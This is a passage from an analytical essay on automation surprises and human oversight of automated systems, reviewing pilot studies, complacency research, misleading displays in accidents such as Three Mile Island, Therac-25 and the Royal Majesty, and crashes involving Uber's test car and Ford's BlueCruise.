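Most of the pilots' mistakes had an outside prompt. In 73 of the 140 cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. The other 28% had no outside prompt. When a controller changes the runway late, the crew has to make several entries quickly while busy with other tasks.

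### What pilots know about the system

In a survey, pilots can report only the gaps in their knowledge that they are aware of. Sarter and Woods therefore tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 with airline experience on the 737-300 and six close to finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor acted as air traffic control. The researchers asked the pilots questions at quiet moments during the flight.

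Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, some of which could be urgent on a real flight.

One of these was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft drives the thrust levers to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it when they described what they would do. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

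Another task was to leave approach mode after the autopilot had locked on to the radio signals that guide an aircraft to the runway. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. Several others suggested pressing the approach button again, which does nothing.

Most of these answers were spoken, and people may do better in a real event than when describing what they would do. Some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the thrust levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready for it. But a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them moving, so the 80% failure rate probably overstates how many would fail on a runway, although it is still a fair measure of how many did not know the rule.

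In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested knowledge with a written questionnaire. It described five cases of working automation doing something unexpected and asked 202 airline pilots to explain them. Of the 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable, all answered the takeoff question and 89 answered each of the others.

| What the aircraft did | Explanation | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
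|---|---|---|
| Flew through the runway's guidance signal after a sharp turn towards it | It approached at too steep an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It was already capturing the old altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff despite a command to turn | It does not accept turns until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
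| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so it held its heading | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit on a programmed descent | Its position, height and speed did not allow it to meet the limit | 21% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but these appear to be the numbers of pilots, not percentages.)

Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand the automation less well as it gets more complex. The first case in the table needs little special knowledge, because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot the runway signal for the same reason as the autopilot. The next two cases have no equivalent in manual flight. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight management computer, most of which the pilot cannot see.

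Five is a small number of cases for establishing a trend, and the scoring was strict. A pilot who wrote nothing got the same mark as one who wrote something wrong, and some of the cases did not apply to the aircraft the pilot was flying at the time. So I would not read the 21% as the share of pilots who could cope with that descent. But the gap between 83% and 21% is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

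Pilots' rank, years of flying, flight hours and source of training did not predict the quality of their explanations. But de Boer and Hurts found that pilots with less flying experience were surprised more often. In Sarter and Woods' survey, 54% of pilots who were new to computerised cockpits said there were features they did not understand, compared with 11% of those who had used them before, although the second group had only 19 pilots.

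These findings can be reconciled if experience mainly teaches pilots what the automation will do and not why. A pilot who has seen the aircraft fail to make a turn after takeoff will expect it next time and has little need to know why. Sarter and Woods noticed that pilots settled on a few familiar methods and worked around the rest, so they had less and less incentive to learn more. Pilots may also not realise that their knowledge is incomplete. Only eight of the pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small.

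### Too much trust, or the wrong picture

De Boer and Dekker compare two rival accounts of what goes wrong in a pilot's thinking. One is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model of complacency and automation bias, and the other is Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 "sense-making" model.

According to the complacency model, operators learn to check a system less when it keeps working. They pay less attention to evidence that it has gone wrong, lose track of the situation and are eventually surprised. Laboratory studies of monitoring support the idea that people check reliable systems less. In the sense-making model, operators may be paying attention, but they interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation. They explain away or overlook whatever does not fit until the mismatch becomes too large, then revise that understanding.

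The two accounts differ on the crew whose aircraft failed to start down from 29,000 feet. On the first, the crew did not check the cruising altitude in the computer because the descent had always begun on time, which suggests getting pilots to check more. On the second, they did not know that this entry could stop the descent, so they could have looked at every display and still seen nothing wrong. That suggests teaching pilots what the entry does, or changing the system so that the entry does not matter.

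De Boer and Dekker tested the models by deriving three predictions from each and comparing them with the Dutch pilots' answers. All three comparisons, they argue, favour sense-making:

- **Trust.** If excessive trust causes surprises, a surprise should reduce trust sharply. But 106 of 180 pilots (59%) reported no change, and only 17 (9%) reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale.
- **Discovery.** A complacent pilot should need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. But 89% of pilots said they had noticed it themselves.
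- **Cause.** Pilots should blame excessive trust and poor awareness if the complacency model is right, and poor knowledge if the sense-making model is right. They chose excessive trust in 38 cases, which the paper gives as 12%.

I think this test is weaker evidence than De Boer and Dekker take it to be. The trust result is the most persuasive of the three, but under the complacency model a single failure may reduce trust considerably; it need not. The pilots were also mostly experienced, and they were describing their latest surprise, not their first. A pilot who has had three surprises a year for a decade has probably already adjusted. The statistical tests do not help, because they show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither model predicted that they would be.

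A more basic problem with the result on discovery is that pilots cannot recall surprises they never discovered. They may also more readily remember the ones they caught themselves, as De Boer and Dekker acknowledge. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, air traffic control noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of cases, and in 69% of cases where the aircraft had strayed off course. In the Dutch survey, no pilot credited air traffic control with the discovery. Incident reports probably over-represent deviations that a controller saw, so the true share may lie in between.

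The reported percentages for causes use different denominators. Pilots could choose several causes for each surprise, and gave 315 for 180 surprises. The 12% for excessive trust is 38 of the 315 reasons, but the 63% for "system malfunction", the most common answer, is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, excessive trust comes to 21%. The paper puts lack of knowledge at 19% but does not state the denominator. If that is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the opposite of what the sense-making model predicts. When the survey asked about surprises in general, the two scored almost the same, at 2.9 and 3.1 on a six-point scale.

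The survey's implications therefore depend heavily on how "system malfunction" is interpreted. De Boer and Dekker count it as poor understanding. They argue that certified aircraft systems are so reliable that most of these "malfunctions" must have been normal behaviour the pilot did not recognise. Some surely were, but faults can be rare per flight and still account for a large share of surprises, which are also rare. Trippe and Mauro traced 24% of their cases to the automation or another aircraft system, although few of the reports contained enough information to confirm a fault. If even a third of the Dutch malfunctions were real, the survey would provide much weaker evidence about either model.

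The models are also more compatible than the test suggests. A pilot may fail to check the system because it is usually right, and then fail to understand what it is doing when they do check. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747-400 pilots found both problems. The simulator and questionnaire studies are better evidence than this survey that gaps in knowledge are widespread, but they do not show what share of surprises those gaps cause.

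### What training can repair

Airlines have tended to train pilots in procedures. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300. The crews quickly picked up the "recipes" for standard tasks, but late in the course many still could not apply what they knew to an unfamiliar situation. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff but be unable to work out what that meant for abandoning a takeoff. In a 2013 survey by Barbara Holder, cited by van Leeuwen and colleagues, only 25% of pilots felt adequately prepared for the automation on their current aircraft, and 61% had run into multiple problems in their first six months.

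Mauro and colleagues want training to cover four things about every mode: what it controls, where it gets its data, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to. The list is sensible, since a pilot who knew the last item for altitude capture could have explained the second case in the table. But they based the list on their results and did not test whether teaching it reduces surprises.

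Van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a training experiment with 45 private and commercial pilots who had not qualified on any airliner. All received the same lesson on how the autopilot worked, then spent two hours in a simulator in which sensors and other parts of the system failed. One group had to work out each failure unaided, another received two hints, and the instructor told a third in advance what would fail and how to respond. Every pilot then practised the correct response.

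In six test flights afterwards, the pilots who had explored with hints were significantly more likely than the other two groups to diagnose the failure correctly. Those who had explored without hints did not have this advantage, so it seems that pilots need to struggle with a problem without getting completely stuck. The tests took place on the same day, in a simulated light aircraft, and involved equipment failures. It is unknown whether an airline pilot would still benefit a year later, when a system that is working properly does something unexpected.

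Better understanding will not remove every cause of surprise. The 54 data entry reports in Sarter and Woods' survey came largely from running three versions of the software, and the obvious remedy is to run one. In addition to better training, Trippe and Mauro recommend fewer disruptive instructions from air traffic control and displays that predict the flight path. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together US government and industry, concluded in 2013 that training could be better but had not been able to eliminate these errors.

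Knowing a rule well may be of little use without the current facts. For example, a pilot can learn that the autopilot will not turn the aircraft until it reaches a certain height after takeoff. On most aircraft, though, the cockpit does not show this height and the pilot cannot change it.

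## Displays that do not show the system's true state

A display that shows something false is more dangerous than one that leaves out a fact, because an operator who knows the system well will reason correctly from the false information to the wrong conclusion. This happens in two main ways. The display may show the command someone gave when the equipment has done something else. Or it may accurately show what the automation has calculated when the automation is using bad sensor data and gives no sign of it.

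A sensor that measures what the equipment did will reveal a failed command but not bad data, because equipment controlled using bad data still does exactly what the automation commanded. Only another source of information about the outside world can reveal that mistake.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the signal

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at a nuclear power plant on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let some of the water out. The reactor shut down within seconds. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the event would have been little more than an inconvenience if the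 valve had closed.

A lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut. The plant had fitted the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the lamp did not measure the valve's actual position.

The crew had other evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe leading from it was hot, and under one emergency procedure a temperature of 200°F indicated an open valve. Recorded temperatures reached 285°F. But the pipe normally ran at close to 200°F because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor expected it to take some time to cool after the valve had opened. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, which meant there was a leak, but by then the crew had received more than 100 alarms.

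Another reading misled the operators, with even worse results. The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water at high pressure. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the tank. The level reading was accurate, but a high level no longer meant that the reactor was full. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Over a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the core was severely damaged.

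The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. One operator testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the backup valve, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

The lamp only partly explains the delay of over two hours. The commission also blamed confusing procedures and poor training, and an earlier incident supports its conclusion. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. They too had wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, but their reactor was running at only 9% power and the incident had no serious consequences.

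### Therac-25: a correction that reached only part of the machine

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either X-rays or electrons. Making X-rays takes a far more intense electron beam than treating a patient with electrons directly, and a turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each treatment. The machine was involved in six known major accidents between 1985 and 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) traced two of them, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, to the way the software handled corrections.

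On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and pressed the return key several times to accept the remaining values. She was quick at this. The software went through the following steps:

1. One routine read the original entry and set the beam for X-rays.
2. The routine then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. It was supposed to watch for edits during this time, but because of a programming error it stopped checking after the first part of the delay.
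3. The operator's correction changed the mode on the screen, and a separate routine moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The beam settings did not change.

The screen read "verified" and "beam ready". According to *The Operator Interface*, which describes the software version in use at the time, "verified" meant the values the operator had set by hand in the treatment room matched those typed at the console. The software did not compare the beam settings with the turntable's position.

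When the operator turned on the Therac-25's beam, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of 202 units of radiation. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The screen showed a command that the machine had only partly carried out, and the dose-measuring chambers that might have exposed this read low because the intense beam had saturated them.

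The best evidence came from the patient, who felt something like an electric shock, tried to get up and pounded on the door. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The mismatch between the screen and the beam lasted only as long as the treatment, but the clinic did not discover it for three weeks. Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the malfunction, and tests found nothing wrong with the machine. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient. Both men died from their overdoses. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. They found that it depended on how fast they typed, and AECL's engineer had typed too slowly to trigger it.

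### The Cambrian line: a check that relied on the thing being checked

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no trackside speed signs. A control centre sends speed limits, including temporary ones, to a screen in the driver's cab. On 20 October 2017, a driver reported a fault with this screen after his train had travelled at about 80 km/h through a stretch with a temporary limit of 30 km/h. The limit was there so that people using a level crossing would see trains in time.

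*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's rail accident investigators (RAIB), reports that the computer that sends instructions to trains had restarted itself late on the evening before the incident, erasing its temporary speed limits. A second computer should have sent them again but did not, probably because its database was corrupt.

Before letting trains run again, the signallers compared the limits on their screen with a printed list, as the procedure required. Every limit was there with a green flag beside it, the sign that it was in force. But the same software sent the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, the limits did not go out, and the screen still showed the green flags from before the restart. The button for resuming service also became active when it should have stayed locked.

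The safety case depended on the signallers' check. The system required the highest of the four safety levels used in railway signalling, but the second computer did not meet it, and the designers relied on a human check to make up the difference. This check could work only if the screen had its own source of information. RAIB found that no written requirement said so explicitly, and that the software developers were probably unaware of it.

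The signallers could not reasonably have used the other clues. After a normal restart the flags disappear and come back one at a time. This time they all came back together, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. An error message would also have appeared briefly in an equipment room where no one normally works. Drivers had a better chance of spotting the fault because they receive weekly notices of temporary limits, yet three drove over the line that morning without reporting a problem. The false display lasted about 11 hours, and nobody was hurt.

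### Royal Majesty: a position without satellites

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite antenna had come loose. The receiver kept producing positions, but it now calculated them by dead reckoning, using the last known position and the ship's heading and speed, without accounting for drift from wind and current. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping, the receiver's alarm lasted one second and the officers' console showed no perceivable change.

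The autopilot steered by these positions for about 33.5 hours. On the evening of 10 June the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. It had drifted off course at an average of only about half a knot. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The autopilot was holding the ship to its track as instructed, but the track was in the wrong place. No display on the bridge misreported a command, as the lamp at Three Mile Island had. The map on the radar showed the ship within 200 metres of its route. The officers plotted its position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the same receiver, so the chart showed the same error.

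The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) describes the system's alarm for differences of more than 200 metres between the receiver's position and one that the autopilot had worked out by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same heading and speed, the two positions matched however far the ship drifted.

The NTSB's full report describes a good deal of independent evidence:

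- The bridge had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since at a steady rate of drift the error would have been about 14 miles by then.
- At 18:45 the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was a different buoy. He could not confirm it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun, and he did not mention this to the captain.
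- Lookouts reported a yellow light and then high red lights, at a time when red-lit radio towers on Nantucket should have been too far away to see. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them.

The second officer also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A depth alarm might still have saved the ship, but the crew had left it at zero. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* calculates that the alarm would have sounded over two earlier shoals at its proper setting of 3 metres.

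The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause. This is a fair criticism of the second officer, who had several reports that did not fit the displayed position. It explains less about the error of the chief officer, who took the wrong buoy as confirmation of the false position because it appeared at the expected time, bearing and distance.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a landing at 2,000 feet

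Bad data can also make an automatic system perform a normal function at the wrong time. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) reported its investigation in *Crashed during approach*.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground with radio waves. The autothrottle used the left one, which was reading −8 feet. At a real height of about 2,000 feet, the autothrottle switched to the mode it uses just before touchdown and pulled the engines back to idle. Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path as the aircraft slowed.

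The crew could see the label "RETARD", the thrust levers at idle, the false height on the captain's display, and an airspeed that eventually fell well below the 144 knots they had selected. The landing gear warning had also sounded much too early in the descent. But they had joined the approach path from above and needed to lose both height and speed, so for a while they expected idle thrust. They were also late with their landing checklist. The engines had been at idle for about a minute and a half when the stall warning sounded at around 460 feet. The first officer pushed the levers forward, but the autothrottle was still on and moved them back as the captain took over.

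The aircraft's recorder showed that the same altimeter fault had occurred on two other recent landings, both of which ended safely. Crews can therefore catch this failure, and lapses in the pilots' monitoring contributed to the crash. But the right altimeter was giving a correct height, and the automation did not use it to check the left one. The 737 MAX's flight control software later relied on a single sensor in a similar way.

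### Autopilots that hide a growing problem

On the Turkish aircraft, the autopilot's steady path made the loss of speed less obvious. Autopilots can mask problems this way even when every sensor is working. According to AVweb, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US safety group, has warned that pilots may not notice ice, fuel imbalances or faulty sensor inputs while the autopilot holds heading or altitude.

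If one wing tank empties faster than the other, the heavier wing tends to drop, and the autopilot moves the ailerons, the control surfaces on the wings, to hold it up. As long as the autopilot can compensate, the aircraft stays nearly level and the pilot sees little effect from the imbalance. When the imbalance exceeds the most the autopilot can correct, the aircraft starts to roll, although the problem may have been building for an hour. If the autopilot then disconnects, or the pilot disconnects it without holding the controls in position, the correction suddenly disappears and the pilot must counter the full rolling force at once.

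If an aircraft needs a constant correction to stay on its flight path, a pilot flying by hand would feel a steady pull on the controls. When the autopilot makes the correction, the only signs may be an off-centre control wheel, a trim indicator or a slow loss of speed.

An autopilot can mask a growing control problem until it disconnects, as happened in two accidents. In 1985 an outer engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level until it could move the controls no further. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. In 1997 a Comair Embraer 120 collected ice while approaching Detroit. Its autopilot was countering a growing tendency to roll when it disconnected, and the aircraft rolled out of control and crashed, killing all 29 people on board.

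The remedy is to show how much correction the autopilot is applying, *u*, and how much it has left, *u*<sub>max</sub> − |*u*|. An alert near the limit is useful but late, and a display of the trend would give the pilot more time. The committee simply advises pilots to know the autopilot's limitations and how to disconnect it quickly.

### Measuring the outcome

The direct remedy for a display that shows only commands is to add a sensor that measures the result. After Three Mile Island, US regulators required plants to have a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. They also required instruments that combine temperature and pressure to show how close the cooling water is to boiling. The crew had needed to know this and had tried to infer it from the water level in a tank.

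The Therac-20 provides the best evidence that an independent measurement works. This older machine contained the same software error as the Therac-25, but it had separate circuits that monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on in the wrong state. According to Leveson and Turner, the error killed patients on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing.

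AECL eventually fitted the Therac-25 with a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is unsafe, and a sensor for the position of the turntable. These protect the patient even if the display is wrong and the operator believes it, but they do not make the display more accurate. Similarly, the blown fuses in Chicago protected people for years without showing what was wrong.

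A sensor also has to work in the conditions it is there to detect. The Therac-25's dose chambers were accurate at normal doses but failed during overdoses. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission that investigated Three Mile Island, noted that the plant's instruments had enough range to diagnose the accident but that the control room displayed only part of that range.

### Comparing independent sources

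When the data may be bad, a system needs a second source to compare with the first. If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, the system can usually reject the one that disagrees with the other two.

The benefit of comparing two readings depends on their sources being independent. If each reading is wrong once in 1,000 hours of use, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours. If both pass through a component that fails once in 1,000 hours, the second reading adds almost no protection. The Royal Majesty's position alarm and the Cambrian signallers' check each relied on a single source, although both appeared to compare two. Counting the displays is therefore not enough, and designers need to trace each reading to its source.

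On the Cambrian line, RAIB concluded that the incident would have been prevented either by separate paths for sending the temporary speed limits and reporting them back, or by a monitor on the software that failed. In France, engineers had already changed a sister system to keep temporary limits in permanent memory, so that a restart no longer erased them. This is probably the best of the three solutions, because nobody has to check that the limits have come back, a task that people were badly placed to do.

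### Announcing degraded operation

The Royal Majesty's receiver signaled the loss of satellites only with a one-second alarm and small letters on its own display. An officer who came on watch an hour later could not have heard the alarm. A warning about a lasting condition should continue as long as the condition does, and it should appear where people are looking. Equipment that uses the receiver's positions needs the information too, and the NTSB (1997) found that the receiver's output should have identified whether those positions came from satellites or from dead reckoning.

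Even a persistent warning may fail if people do not tell each other what it means. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a ship on which several alarms were sounding for a lost satellite signal as the watch changed at 02:00. The electronic chart and one radar had switched to dead reckoning. The officer going off duty had seen this problem before and assumed, without checking, that his colleague knew the cause and what to do.

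### Whether more transparent displays help

A display can also show the automation's current goal, how well it is performing and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this transparency, and it overlaps with the observability that Christoffersen and Woods asked for. It has helped in several simulator experiments.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested whether showing a decision aid's confidence helps pilots handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a computer aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its moment-to-moment confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was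 not working.

In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007), Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display for cars with adaptive cruise control. A changing shape showed the gap to the car in front, how fast it was closing and the time left before a collision. When the car in front braked harder than the cruise control could match, drivers with the display did not crash, and they braked sooner and more consistently than drivers without it.

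But more information does not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) asked people to guide a simulated convoy with a route planner whose advice was right about two-thirds of the time. People who saw the planner's reasons accepted less of its bad advice than those who saw none. But when the researchers added more detail to the reasons, performance got worse again and people deferred to the planner more. By contrast, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that operators choosing plans for unmanned vehicles did better with each added layer of explanation and did not report a higher workload.

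The difference may arise because a falling confidence level or a closing gap helps the operator decide whether to step in, whereas additional background competes for attention with the operator's other tasks. These experiments were not designed to settle that question, and they used short sessions in which problems came up far more often than in real operations.

Even a well-designed display cannot show a problem that the system has not detected. On the Royal Majesty, a good trend display would have shown the ship moving smoothly up the middle of the traffic lanes when it was actually off course.

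## Watching a system that rarely fails

Somebody has to watch the road, the sea or the process itself to catch what the automation misses. This is tedious when the automation is good, because it may miss nothing for months. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this for long. There is now better evidence than she had, including records of where two drivers were looking when their cars failed to brake.

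### Why people miss rare failures

Attention declines the longer a person watches. In one simulator experiment, drivers spent 40 minutes watching for hazards that a partially automated car might fail to handle. They did worse as the drive went on and when the watching was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching is tiring. Another common explanation for the decline is boredom, in which the mind wanders because there is too little to do. Both may be right, but they suggest different remedies: shorter spells of watching for fatigue, and more to do for boredom.

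People are also more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two laboratory experiments with very short clips of driving scenes. When half the scenes contained a hazard, younger people needed clips of about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older people needed just under half a second. When only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

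A driver's own experience adds to the problem. Suppose a car fails to handle something on one trip in 1,000. After 500 trips, the chance that its driver has never seen it fail is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%. Most drivers of this car would believe that it always copes, because they would never have seen it fail.

More reliable automation can be safer overall even if it makes the driver less attentive. If the automation misses a share *m* of hazards and the driver catches a share *d* of those, then *m*(1 − *d*) get past both. Suppose an improved system cuts *m* from 10% to 1%, but the driver becomes so inattentive that *d* falls from 80% to 20%. The share that gets past both still falls, from 2% to 0.8%. But a designer who assumed that the driver would still catch 80% would have predicted 0.2%, a quarter of the actual share.

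### The complacency experiments

The best-known experiments on complacency come from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults do three tasks, loosely based on flying, at the same time on a computer screen. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task was to watch four gauges for faults, and a computer did most of it.

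Sixteen faults occurred in every 10 minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

For some participants the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of them, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% under both arrangements.

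Participants with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the unchanging computer caught far fewer, and the difference was significant from the second 10-minute block onwards. In the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no faults. The group with the unchanging computer then improved but did not catch up, although both groups had been equally good at the task by hand.

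A 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reports that the gap began at about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, people detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Participants were therefore able to watch the gauges, but they stopped doing so when they had other work and the computer's reliability was constant.

This research does not prove that operators monitor worse as automation gets more reliable, though people often cite it as proof. Participants whose computer caught 9 of 16 faults did not monitor significantly better than those whose computer caught 14, which surprised the researchers. Monitoring depended on whether the reliability changed. The groups were also small, and both levels of reliability were far below those of any system in service. The experiments with rare hazards and some of the field studies of drivers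 are better evidence on how the level of reliability affects monitoring.

This may not have been complacency, since the researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But the participants with the alternating computer had the same instructions and did not differ significantly from the others on the joystick task. The others could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on their other tasks.

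*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that sets out Parasuraman and Manzey's model, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. Better training may still correct a pilot's misunderstanding of an automation mode, but there is less reason to expect it to keep a driver watching an empty road.

### The test car in Tempe

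On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel to step in if necessary.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 45 mph put it a little over 110 metres away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

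The safety driver was looking down towards her phone, near the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The police determined that she had been watching a television show, and she was later prosecuted. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down. It also noted that the pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk and had taken drugs that can impair judgement.

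Uber had removed several other protections that might have made up for the safety driver's inattention. It had deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's own software did not brake hard in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to do so. The company had also moved to a single operator in each car.

That operator was on her second lap of an established test route, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. She was much like Parasuraman's participants whose computer's reliability stayed constant, except that she had chosen her other task. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's failure to address automation complacency as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving.

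### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Unlike the Tempe car, which was a prototype with a paid monitor, BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that Ford sells to the public. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must still watch the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

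| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Time the obstacle was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if a car ahead hid it |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's alcohol level | No signs of intoxication at the scene | Estimated at 0.14–0.19 g/dL |
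| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The cars had two systems that might have slowed them. One was the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle in front. Above 65 mph, it is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, even one it has detected. Ford told the NTSB that the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and that braking hard for no reason on a highway is also dangerous.

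The other was automatic emergency braking, which has no such cut-off but acts only when the radar and camera together give it high confidence in a hazard. In Philadelphia the combined sensors registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0, when braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio the module that should have stored this data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

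The owner's manual warns that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it does not mention the 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles, and drivers are unlikely to discover it themselves. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never detected moving, which excludes a car that slows to a halt in a queue ahead. A driver may therefore have watched the car stop correctly behind other vehicles in traffic jams hundreds of times.

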